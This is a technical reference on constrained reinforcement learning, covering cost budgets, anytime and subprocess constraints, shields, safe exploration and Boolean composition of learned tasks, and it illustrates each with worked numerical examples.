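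If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, an optimal policy that never incurs it is also optimal among the policies that never exceed the budget. Training has to use a finite penalty n, so the guarantee becomes approximate. In a test with a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but at values of 10,000 and above some runs went over again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

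In the same test, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO learned something like the risky policy. They met the average limit with low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others, even though the environment was deterministic. The Sauté version of TRPO did best overall. With the penalty but without z in the state, the policy could not tell how much of its budget remained, so it left much of it unused. On harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs of the full method still exceeded the budget.

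If costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall, so a limit on the final total also holds at every earlier step. If some costs are negative, the total can exceed the limit partway through and still end below it. A trip that burns 60 litres of fuel, takes on 40 and burns another 20 has a net consumption of 40 litres, but a car with a 50-litre tank runs out before it reaches the filling station. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies the anytime constraint, which requires every partial sum of costs to stay within the budget with probability 1.

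When a cost budget must hold on every run, a policy that doesn't remember its accumulated cost can do arbitrarily worse than one that does, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose a robot's first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does, and its total cost may never exceed 1. In the second step it can wait at no cost, or dash at a cost of 1 for a reward of x. Without memory it must always wait, because dashing would break the budget whenever the first step cost 1. With memory it can dash whenever the first step cost 0, which earns x/2 on average, and x can be arbitrarily large.

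Unlike in a CMDP, the best policy here needs memory. It doesn't need to randomize, as the best CMDP policy may, because at each point it can replace a random choice with the best of the actions it was choosing among. The problem is also harder to solve. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single state, because this includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, with rewards as values and costs as weights. With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

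McMahan and Zhu solve the problem by working forward from the start, listing every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach using only actions that cannot immediately break the budget. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP. Its size depends on the number of distinct cost totals, which can reach 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, after 15 steps of arbitrary costs. Solving a 15-step problem exactly took around a minute. The faster version rounds costs down to a coarse unit, so the true total can exceed the budget by up to a chosen margin. With a 10% margin, it solved 100-step problems in about 2 seconds. Lowering the budget beforehand prevents the overrun but may reduce reward.

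### Single states and the worst violation ahead

A state-wise constraint limits the cost at each step, for example c(s, a) ≤ 1 in every state the robot visits. This rules out the risky policy if the injury's cost of 100 falls in one step, but not if it builds up as 1 per step over 100 steps. State-wise limits therefore suit speed or distance better than wear or exposure, where the harm accumulates.

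The policy needs only the current state, or the state and the time if the limit varies. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that such limits often amount to a set of safe actions for each state and time. In a small known MDP, one can delete the unsafe actions, then keep deleting any action that might lead to a state with no safe action left, until nothing changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then choose among the remaining actions. The repeated deletion is necessary because a robot that has not yet broken any limit may already be moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall.

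Reachability values measure how close the robot is to that situation. Let h(s) be the size of the violation in state s, with negative values for safe states. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest achievable value of the largest h from now on. If actions have certain outcomes, it satisfies

V(s) = max(h(s), the minimum over actions of V(s′)).

Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a wall and h is 0.5 minus its distance from the wall. At 2 metres, h is −1.5, so the robot currently meets the constraint. But if it needs 1.8 metres to stop, it will end up 0.2 metres from the wall, so V is already 0.3. If V were 0 or less, some policy could keep the robot safe forever. Dynamic programming or a learned critic can compute V by repeating the update. The policy doesn't need to track history, because the largest violation still to come depends only on the present state.

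How V treats random outcomes matters. If each delivery policy incurs its cost in a single step, the expected largest violation is 1 for both, so averaging again fails to distinguish them. The largest violation in the worst possible outcome is 1 for one policy and 100 for the other. This measure distinguishes them, but using it can lead to very cautious policies when almost anything has some small chance of happening.

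### A plan can stop being optimal or feasible

An expected-cost budget applies at the start of a run, and its consequences can look strange later. The classic example comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses its numbers. With probability 1/2, the agent goes to region 1, where it gets no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction and can choose region 2, where the reward is 10 per step, or region 3, where the reward is 20 per step and it spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

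Choosing region 3 would make the average (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent must choose region 2. An agent that started at the junction would choose region 3, because 10% is within the limit. The plan that is optimal from the start is therefore not optimal from the junction. Chong and colleagues show that it becomes optimal again if the limit at the junction is lowered to the 5% that remains after accounting for region 1. But an agent at the junction can no longer enter region 1, so it's odd for region 1's risk to restrict its choice.

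In their own example, the later limit is too loose. A person has a small chance of winning a lottery and must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%. Without a win, sensible spending leads to a share of 20%, and the unused 10 points loosen the limit that applies after a win. If the chance of winning is 1%, that limit comes to 1,020%. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the limit has no effect, and the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. Someone who began life as a winner and followed this plan would break the 30% limit. The risky delivery policy meets its limit in the same way, because its 99 harmless runs offset the injury in the average.

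Haviv proposed applying the cost limit to every run instead of to the average over runs. This rules out the lottery-winner case, but it also makes his example infeasible, because half the runs enter region 1, where they exceed the limit, whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues would limit only the costs that depend on the agent's decisions, which in this example are those in regions 2 and 3.

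Risk measures have similar problems. Suppose the mean cost of the worst half of runs must not exceed 2. A policy always costs 2 on quiet days, and on busy days it costs 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The worst half averages 2 on either kind of day. But if both kinds are equally likely and the operator does not yet know which it is, the worst half averages 2.5, so the operator must reject the policy even though it will be acceptable on either kind of day. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, discuss a case of this kind and a stranger one with a limit on variance. In the second case, one policy costs 10 or 20 in total with equal probability, and another adds unnecessary cost after a low-cost start so that the total is always 20. If the variance must be below 25, only the second policy qualifies. Their remedy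 is to include the risk limit in the state and assign each possible next state its own limit, so that together these limits respect the current one.

### Limits on every continuation

Gan and Mandal require the cost limit to hold again from every point a run can reach. A history h is the sequence of states and actions so far, ending in the current state s. In a subprocess-constrained MDP (S-CMDP), the policy must satisfy

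V_c(h) ≤ θ(s) for every history h that it reaches with positive probability,

where V_c(h) is the expected discounted cost from now on, given h, and θ(s) is a limit set for each state. The objective is still the expected discounted reward from the start. Past costs do not count, unlike in an anytime constraint.

With a limit of 1 in every state, whether the risky delivery policy is allowed depends on where its risk comes from. If chance puts the robot in a state where a cost of 100 is unavoidable, the expected cost from that state is 100 and the policy violates the limit. If the robot chooses the dangerous action with probability 1%, the expected cost just before the choice is 1 and the policy meets the limit. An S-CMDP therefore rules out policies that can reach a state where the expected cost is too high, but it still averages over what happens after each state.

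Gan and Mandal's first example has three states. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃ and then ends. In s₃, action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action a has a reward and cost of 0. All other rewards and costs are 0. The expected cost can be at most 0 from s₁ and at most 1 from s₂ or s₃. A stationary policy chooses b in s₃ with the same probability regardless of the starting state. Any positive probability would break the limit for s₁, so every feasible stationary policy has an expected reward of 0. A policy that depends on the starting state can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which meets every limit and gives an expected discounted reward of γ/2.

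Restricting the search to stationary policies doesn't make the problem easier. Gan and Mandal prove that, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, there are positive constants ε and δ for which it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy within ε of the best feasible stationary one, even if the policy may exceed each limit by δ.

The proof encodes the puzzle of finding truth values that satisfy a set of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". The process enters a random clause, the policy picks one of its three terms, and the next state is the variable in that term. At the variable, one action has a reward and cost of 0, and the other has a reward and cost of 1. A term without "not" yields γ in both reward and cost before the variable is reached, and the cost limit there is γ, so the policy must then choose the action worth 0. A term with "not" yields nothing at first, so the policy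 must choose the action worth 1 to earn the same amount. A stationary policy cannot do both at the same variable. Its choice at each variable acts as a truth value, and it earns the maximum reward, γ³, only if these values satisfy every clause. It is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles where every clause can be satisfied from those where at most, say, 90% can, so approximation doesn't help.

A policy with memory avoids the puzzle because it can store which term it picked. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, so a table of actions for every history would be far too large. Gan and Mandal instead use value-set iteration, which computes actions as needed.

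For each state, the method computes the set of all (expected reward, expected cost) pairs that some feasible policy can achieve from there. It starts with a square that contains every possible pair. Each iteration computes which pairs the agent can obtain by randomizing over actions in the current state and then achieving pairs from the next states' current sets, and discards those whose cost exceeds θ(s). The sets can only shrink, and they converge to the true ones. Gan and Mandal prove this using the fact that applying the update to larger sets always produces larger sets, so an iteration that starts with sets containing the true ones converges to the largest solution. The usual convergence proof for value iteration relies on each update bringing any two estimates closer together, which does not hold here, and giving every state an empty set would also satisfy the equations.

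At the start, the agent picks the pair with the highest reward as its target. At each step, it finds an action distribution and a target for each possible next state that together produce the current target. It then takes an action and continues with the new target, which is the only memory it needs. In the three-state example, the achievable pairs in s₃ are (q, q) for q from 0 to 1, where q is the probability of b. In s₂ they are (γq, γq), and in s₁ only (0, 0) remains. The best plan gives s₁ the target (0, 0) and s₂ the target (γ, γ). The agent then arrives in s₃ with a target of either (0, 0) or (1, 1), which determines whether it chooses a or b.

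The exact sets can become very complicated, so the practical version places them on a grid with spacing (1 − γ) · min(ε, δ/2). For a fixed γ, it finds in polynomial time a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum and which exceeds each limit by at most δ. The grid can still be very large, with about 16 million points per state when γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, so the published code searches only for the corners of each set. On an example with 4 states and 5 actions, it converged after 37 iterations. The method needs a known transition function, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of costs.

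S-CMDPs solve half of Haviv's problem, because a feasible policy stays feasible after every possible outcome. If the limit after a lottery win is 30%, for example, the winner may not squander the winnings. But the policy is not necessarily optimal from a later state. An agent that started in s₃ would choose b, while one that arrives there from s₁ must choose a. An operator who switches to another policy partway through a run would therefore have to pass on the current target as well as the state.

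### Shields and Lyapunov functions

A shield enforces a limit by restricting what the agent may do at each step, both during and after training. The limit is usually an avoidance constraint, which requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most p. The simplest shields block individual actions. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli restrict the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

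Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a promised probability of staying safe to the state. Suppose a robot has promised 99% and is equally likely to reach either of two next states. It can promise 100% in one and 98% in the other. The shield rejects any choice whose promises average less than 99%, or that includes a promise no policy could keep. These promises work like the targets in value-set iteration. The method also covers nested requirements, such as a high probability of staying in places from which a collision is unlikely. They prove that their algorithm is safe throughout training and optimal among safe policies. Checking whether a promise can be kept requires transition probabilities, so the guarantee depends on information that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment wouldn't have.

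Lyapunov methods, named after a tool for proving stability in control theory, turn a budget on expected cost into a condition on each action. A function L(s) gives each state an allowance for future cost, which is at most d at the start. In state s, the agent may only use action probabilities for which the expected immediate cost plus γ times the expected allowance of the next state is at most L(s). Applying this condition step after step shows that the expected total cost is at most d. The policy needs no memory, but the limit is still an average, so the risky delivery policy can still satisfy it. According to Sootla and colleagues, such methods based on control theory require strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the model and a safe policy to start from.

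### Safety during learning

A finished policy can satisfy any of these limits even if the agent broke them thousands of times during training. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté RL does not address violations during training, and McMahan and Zhu leave learning without violations as an open question. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping every policy the agent tries within the limit while still gathering enough information to improve.

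Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve a version of this problem for budgets on expected cost. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws many random models of how the robot might respond to its actions and narrows them as data comes in. Before each episode, it looks for a policy that meets a slightly tightened budget in every model. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The policy must also encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty in the models. If the policy that looks best already does this, the requirement adds no exploration. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn.

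Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, training ends after finitely many episodes, and the final policy is nearly optimal. It is nearly optimal only among policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. The proof also assumes a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe for every model within that bound. Some such assumption is necessary, because an agent that knows nothing cannot be sure that its first action is safe.

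The theoretical safety margin, ζ√k · T²C/σ, can be very large. Here ζ is the distance between the true model and the closest sample, k the number of state dimensions, T the episode length, C the largest cost per step and σ the noise level. With k = 4, T = 50, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the margin is 50,000ζ, so the closest sample must be within 0.00002 of the true model to keep the margin below 1. In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that they needed far fewer models than the theory requires.

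In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding the budget in any training iteration, over five seeds. A version that applied the budget only to the average model exceeded it on both tasks. SBSRL was then used to train a small race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with neural networks as models and recorded driving data as a starting point. Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The theorem does not cover the neural network version.

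SBSRL limits only the expected cost of each episode, so the risky delivery policy would be acceptable at every stage of training. Vignola and colleagues name state-wise limits as future work.

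## Composing tasks with Boolean operations

Each constrained method described so far trains an agent for one task. A separate line of research does not use budgets, but it provides rules for combining learned tasks with "and", "or" and "not". Under strict conditions these rules are zero-shot, meaning they give the best policy for the combined task without further training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) proved the main result, which covers goal-reaching tasks, in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*.

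### Tasks that differ only in where they end

In the simplest test of the algebra, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. It can move one cell at a time or stay put, and staying on a goal ends the run. Every move has a reward of −0.1. Ending on a desired goal earns 2, and ending on any other earns −0.1. Each task is defined by its desired goals, which are in the two upper rooms for the task "Top" and in the two left rooms for "Left".

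The algebra first defines the operations on rewards. At each goal, the reward for "or" is the larger of the two tasks' rewards, and the reward for "and" is the smaller. "Not" needs two reference tasks: the universal task, which accepts every goal, and the empty task, which accepts none. The reward for "not Top" is the universal reward plus the empty reward minus the reward for Top. Where the reward for Top is 2, this gives 2 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.1, and where the reward for Top is −0.1, it gives 2.

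The same operations do not work on ordinary value functions. Suppose the agent is in the bottom-right room, 2 steps from the goal there, 7 from the top-right goal, 8 from the bottom-left and 13 from the top-left. Its value for Top is 1.3, from going to the top-right room, and its value for Left is 1.2, from going to the bottom-left room. Only the top-left room satisfies "Top and Left", and neither value contains information about that room.

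An extended value function Q̄(s, g, a) also takes the intended goal g as an input. It is the highest expected total reward after action a in state s when the reward is modified so that ending at any goal other than g brings a large penalty. The penalty must be at least as severe as (r_min − r_max)·D, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards and D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For example, if r_min − r_max is −2.1 and D is 20, this is −42. Stopping early at a nearer goal can never make up for the penalty, so the agent learns how to reach every goal, including those that are undesirable in its task. To act, it picks the action with the highest Q̄ over all goals.

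The rules for combining tasks are then:

- "or": max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- "and": min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- "not": Q̄_universal + Q̄_empty − Q̄

The table applies them from the agent's position in the example. Each entry is the value of taking the shortest path to that room and ending there.

| Task | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | bottom-right |
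| Empty | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | bottom-right |
| Top | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | top-right |
| Left | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | bottom-left |
| Top or Left | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | top-right |
| Top and Left | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | top-left |
| Not Top | −1.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | bottom-right |
| Neither Top nor Left | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 1.8 | bottom-right |

For "neither", the agent ends in a room that satisfies neither base task. It can do so because it learned to reach that room while training for other goals. Earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards, which would give a reward of 0.95 for the top-right room even though that room satisfies only Top.

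### The theorem and its assumptions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the three rules give exactly the extended value function that training on the new task would give. The proof depends on the fact that the best path to a given goal is the same for every task. Each value is therefore a path total P, which all tasks share, plus the reward at the end. For "not", the rule gives

(P + r_universal) + (P + r_empty) − (P + r) = P + (r_universal + r_empty − r),

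which is the path total plus the reward of the negated task. The maximum and minimum also act only on the final reward. Because each result is again an extended value function, the agent can apply the rules repeatedly and evaluate any Boolean formula.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- All tasks have the same states, actions, transition function and goal states.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
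- Rewards differ between tasks only at the goals.
- There is no discounting, and a policy that never reaches a goal has a value of minus infinity.
- The agent has learned the optimal extended value functions.

The tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic only if the rewards at the goals are also limited to two possible values. With three values, for example, "Top and not Top" need not equal the empty task. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, generalises the approach to lattices, which obey fewer laws than Boolean algebras.

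Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only the highest return, and the policy that achieves it may not satisfy the formula. The reward is 2.1 higher at a desired goal than at an undesired one, and each step reduces the return by 0.1. If the top-left room were more than 21 steps further away than the bottom-right one, the optimal policy for "Top and Left" would end in the bottom-right room. A larger reward at desired goals prevents this.

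After learning the tasks Top and Left in the four-room grid, the agent could solve all 16 tasks that Boolean formulas over them can express. Learning an extended value function took a constant factor more samples than learning an ordinary one. With 40 goals, the agent needed 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that supported only "or" needed 40. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained neural networks on a video game in which an agent collects squares and circles of three colours and sees only the screen. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or anything that was blue or square but not both.

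Further tests relaxed the assumptions by giving the grid agent extra reward for being near goals, having its tasks end in different states, or making its moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction. For most of the 16 tasks, the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it.

Sometimes a new task comes as a reward signal, without a formula. *Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) gives an algorithm that looks for a formula over the tasks the agent already knows. If the formula matches the new task, the agent uses the composed policy immediately. Otherwise it learns the task, using the composed policy to speed up learning, and adds the result to its library. The number of tasks in the library eventually settles between the logarithm of the number of goals and the number of goals.

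### Two learned tasks are enough

Each task's entries in the table match those in the same column of either the universal or the empty row. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always holds under the algebra's assumptions when there are two possible final rewards. If a task accepts goal g, its values for g are those of the universal task; otherwise they are those of the empty task. The algebra's inventors pointed out this pattern in 2022 but did not work out its consequences.

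The agent therefore only has to learn the universal and empty tasks, however many goals there are. The original method also learns a set of base tasks that grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so with 16 goals it learns six value functions instead of two. Any two tasks that accept opposite sets of goals, such as Top and "not Top", would also work.

The agent composes tasks by applying set operations to their goals. For "Top or Left", it takes the union of {top-left, top-right} and {top-left, bottom-left}, copies the universal values for those three rooms, and copies the empty value for the fourth. For "and" it takes the intersection, and for "not" it takes the complement.

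With 40 goals there are 2⁴⁰ sets of desired goals, or about a trillion composable tasks. This is useful, but the agent has learned only the skills for reaching 40 places, and the formula determines which of those places count in each task.

In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, the goal-set method reached the optimal policies with less training than the original method. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that taking maxima and minima before the value functions have converged mixes entries from different functions for the same goal. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function but more in total, because it had more functions to train. Both methods ended with similar returns. Composing a task also took less time with goal sets, and the difference grew with the number of goals.

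### When actions have random outcomes

If outcomes are random, the best way to reach either of two goals may differ from the best way to reach each one alone. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give an extreme example with one starting state and an action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set of k goals incurs a penalty of 0.5/k² and leads to each goal in the set with probability 1/k. Reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other goal gives no reward.

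Suppose there are three goals and the task accepts goals 1 and 2. The table gives the expected return of four of the seven actions.

| Action's set of goals | Cost | Chance of a desired goal | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 |
| {1, 3} | 0.125 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.056 | 2/3 | 0.611 |

For every task, the best action is the one for exactly the desired set, so three goals require 7 different policies and ten goals require 1,023. The extended value function does not identify the best action here. Whether the intended goal is 1 or 2, the action for {1, 2} ends on the wrong goal half the time and incurs the large penalty, so its value is much lower than that of the action for the intended goal alone. The composed policy therefore takes the action for {1} or {2} and earns 0.5 instead of 0.875.

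Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method can always be optimal if it picks the best of a small number of stored value functions in each state. The counterexample is a worst case, and they also tested grids in which up to half of all moves slipped. At low slip rates, both composition methods stayed close to the optimum. At the highest rate, both fell short, and the original method did worse. The counterexample is so damaging because the agent can end on the wrong goal by accident. That could not happen in these tests, because the action that ends a run never slipped. The results are therefore little evidence of how the methods would work for a robot that might slide into the wrong place and be unable to leave.

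The original method fell furthest behind the goal-set method on formulas with many "nots". With 16 goals and half of all moves slipping, its return was 0.5 lower when 20–40% of the terms had a "not", and 1.3 lower when 60–80% did. "Not" adds and subtracts three learned functions, so their errors can accumulate, whereas a maximum or minimum always returns one of its inputs. With neural networks in the video game, the two methods performed almost equally at every slip rate, but only one of the five tasks there contained a "not".

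### Avoiding a region on the way

In the original algebra, whether a run succeeds depends only on where it ends. For the formula ¬A ∧ C, the algebra produces a policy that ends in a part of C outside A, but the agent may pass through A to get there. In temporal logic, this task is F (¬A ∧ C), whereas an operator who wants the agent to stay out of A until it reaches C needs ¬A U C.

The limitation comes from the assumption that tasks differ only in their final rewards. The shared rewards can penalise entering A if every task forbids it, but not if only some tasks do. For example, a truck may have to avoid certain neighbourhoods when it carries hazardous materials but not when it is empty.

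That example comes from Leahy, Mann and Serlin's *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (2024), an earlier version of which was titled *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They add two notions of safety to the algebra. Under minimum-violation semantics, the agent reaches its goal while passing through as few other labelled regions as possible, with all such regions counted equally. Under prioritised-safety semantics, it avoids the forbidden regions altogether, even if it has to pass through more of the others. Under both, the agent takes a path that enters no other labelled region if one exists.

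Leahy and colleagues enforce this order with penalties. Each level's penalty is C times the one below it, and C must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. The table shows the penalties for a step reward of −0.1 and C = 20.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Passing through a region other than the intended one | −2 |
| Passing through a forbidden region (prioritised safety only) | −40 |
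| Ending in the intended region when it does not satisfy the task | −40 |
| Ending in any other region | −800 |

Suppose a robot must reach region C and the formula is ¬A ∧ C. One route has 4 ordinary steps and passes through A. Another has 7 ordinary steps and passes through B and D. Leaving out the reward at region C, the route through A totals −2.4 under minimum violation and the route through B and D totals −4.7, so the robot goes through A. Under prioritised safety, the route through A totals −40.4, so the robot goes through B and D. If there were also an empty route of 18 steps, it would total −1.8 and the robot would take it in both cases. An empty route of 30 steps would total −3, so under minimum violation the robot would still go through A. The penalty C must therefore be larger than the total step penalty of any necessary detour. An agent that does not know its environment must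 estimate this penalty or set it very high.

Minimum violation keeps all three original rules, including subtraction for "not". This "not" changes only where the agent may end, so it does not make passing through A any worse than passing through B. For prioritised safety, the agent has to learn "not A" as a separate task with its own penalty for entering A. Subtraction no longer works, so Leahy and colleagues rewrite each formula in negation normal form, in which "not" appears only directly before a label. For example, ¬(A ∨ B) becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B. The agent then needs only the minimum and maximum.

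Leahy and colleagues prove that composition preserves minimum violation when actions have deterministic outcomes. Prioritised safety requires a further assumption, because each learned task stores only its own best path to each goal. Suppose the best path that avoids A passes through B, and the best path that avoids B passes through A. A third path that avoids both may exist, but neither task stores it. The composed policy can then go back and forth forever, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering.

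One remedy is to use only one negated task per formula and learn combinations such as "neither A nor B" in advance. The other is to store additional paths for different sets of regions that the agent may cross at a lower penalty, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of regions. Even then, the policy may chatter if every path to the goal enters a forbidden region.

The same work extends composition to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot. The agent can't compare every possible action, so each task also has a learned policy that proposes an action for each goal. For "and", the agent follows the policy of the task with the lower value, and for "or", the policy of the task with the higher value. The agent must learn every "not" separately, and the proof covers only minimum violation.

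The experiments show that both notions of safety can work. In a small grid with exact value functions, the composed policies followed the intended paths, and prioritised safety worked without the extra assumption. Neural networks learned to collect objects in a grid from images, and to steer a simulated robot using 96 distance readings. The penalties made training harder, so in the image-based grid the agent first learned to reach objects without penalties. The published trajectories come from the best policies over four random seeds, and the paper gives no violation rates.

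These ordered penalties express "avoid this if you can". They cannot express a limit such as "do this on at most one trip in twenty", which a budget on expected cost can. In the two-route example, with the food court as the region to avoid, a robot with a budget of 0.5 takes the short route half the time. With ordered penalties, it always takes the long route, provided that the detour is shorter than C. If the only route led through the food court, a minimum-violation robot would take it on every trip, whatever the budget.

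### Tasks with an order

*Skill Machines* extends the algebra to temporal logic formulas, in which the agent must complete steps in order and obey restrictions along the way. It solves the avoidance problem by adding a memory to the state that records, for each restricted label, whether its truth value has changed since the current step began. If a robot enters a blue region on its way to a button, it ends in "at the button, blue changed" instead of "at the button". These count as different goals, so the original algebra can distinguish runs that entered the blue region from runs that avoided it by where they end.

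The agent learns a skill primitive for each label, which is an extended value function for ending a run when that label is true. It can compute all the primitives from two learned functions, one for the universal task and one for the empty task. However, the memory enlarges the set of goals. With 10 labels, there are up to 2¹¹ (2,048) goals if one label is restricted and up to 2²⁰ (about a million) if every label is.

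The agent then plans on the formula's automaton alone, with a reward of 1 for completing the task, to assign a value to each transition. In each automaton state, it aims for the transition with the highest value and avoids those with a value of zero, which lead to failure. These two conditions form a Boolean formula, which the agent solves by composing the skill primitives.

This can fail with the earlier formula ¬A U (B ∧ F C), whose automaton has a direct transition from "Start" to "Done" when B and C hold at the same step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that transition is worth 1, while reaching B alone is worth 0.9. The agent therefore tries to reach a place where both B and C hold, and if there isn't one, it never completes the task.

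*Skill Machines* excludes such cases by assuming that every transition's condition is achievable from every state. Under this assumption, and with deterministic outcomes and optimal primitives, the composed policy always completes the task and respects its restrictions. The paper also tested an office grid task that violates the assumption, where the plan required two labels that were never true in the same place. The agent failed completely at first but learned the optimal policy after further training. *Comp-LTL* (2024), which builds on the composition rules of Leahy and colleagues, plans with both the automaton and a simplified model of the environment to ensure that the agent can achieve the chosen sequence of labels.

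The composed policy may also take longer than necessary, because it optimises each stage of the task separately. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office. One coffee machine is 2 steps away but 20 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the office. The robot goes to the nearer machine and needs 22 steps instead of 9. The paper proves that an optimal choice of skills for the automaton always exists, but planning on the automaton alone may not find it.

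In the office grid, the agent trained its primitives for 100,000 steps and then performed close to optimally on four tasks without further learning. The hardest task was to deliver all the mail, then bring coffee while anyone was in the office, then patrol four rooms, without ever breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed at it even after 400,000 steps. In a video game with moving targets, the composed policies were also close to optimal on average, but errors in the neural networks sometimes accumulated and caused failures on the two tasks with the most difficult restrictions. For continuous control in Safety Gym, the paper shows only example trajectories.

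The memory records only whether a restricted label has changed, so a robot that has broken one decoration is in the same memory state as one that has broken fifty, and the formula rules out both. Allowing a limited number of breakages would require adding the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL.

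## Why constrained policies do not combine logically

The Boolean rules for goal-reaching tasks work because an extended value function stores how to reach every goal, wanted or not. A constrained policy stores much less. The argument that such policies do not combine has three premises:

- A trained policy records which actions to take, but not what the alternatives were worth.
- Its multiplier is correct for only one task.
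- Its budget limits an average over whole runs.

If these premises hold, the policies for two tasks do not determine the best policy for their combination. The numerical examples below are original to this reference unless a source is named.

### "Or": choices without alternatives

Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 0.5 per run and two tasks, each a single decision. In task A it can deliver, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or wait, with a reward and cost of 0. In task B it can only deliver, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.4. The best constrained policy for A delivers half the time, which earns 5 on average and uses the whole budget. Its multiplier is 10, because the average reward would rise by 10 per unit of extra budget. The policy for B always delivers, earns 6 and leaves 0.1 of the budget unused, so its multiplier is 0.

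For "A or B", the robot may pick any of the three options on each run. The best policy makes A's delivery on one run in six and B's delivery on the rest. Its expected cost is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5, and its expected reward is 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 6 = 6.67. The stored policies have expected rewards of 5 and 6, so neither choosing one nor mixing them can give more than 6. The best policy makes A's delivery on some runs and never waits, but any use of the stored policy for A includes some chance of waiting.

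No rule can derive the best policy for "A or B" from the policies for A and B alone. If the reward for A's delivery were 5 instead of 10, the policy for A would still deliver half the time, but the best policy for "A or B" would never make A's delivery. The same two policies would then have to be combined differently.

Knowing each policy's multiplier, reward and cost would settle that case, but not every case, because an option that is useless in one task can be useful in a combination. Suppose task A also had an express delivery with a reward of 14 and a cost of 1.5. The policy for A would not use it, because mixing it with waiting earns only 4.67 within the budget. A's policy, multiplier, reward and cost would therefore stay the same. But the best policy for "A or B" would now make the express delivery on one run in eleven and earn 6.73.

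One objection is that a randomised policy contains some information about the alternatives. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and its optimal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. If α is 1 and the policy takes one of two actions 73% of the time, that action's value is about 1 higher than the other's.

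For a constrained policy, however, Q is the value of reward minus the multiplier times cost. At A's multiplier of 10, delivering and waiting are both worth 0, so the probabilities do not show that delivering has high reward and high cost while waiting has neither. The probabilities also give only differences in value within a task, so they cannot show whether A or B is worth more. Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *Learning to Compose Skills* that the action distribution may not show how important a subgoal is in the current state. Their system therefore combines richer internal representations of the skills, using a network layer that must itself be trained.

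### The multiplier belongs to one task

The multiplier measures how much more reward could be earned if the cost budget were one unit larger. This depends on the options available, so the multiplier from one task may not apply to another, even if the cost in both is a bump and a bump is equally bad whatever the robot carries. The table gives the reward minus the multiplier times the cost for each option in "A or B".

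| Multiplier | A's delivery | Waiting | B's delivery | Result |
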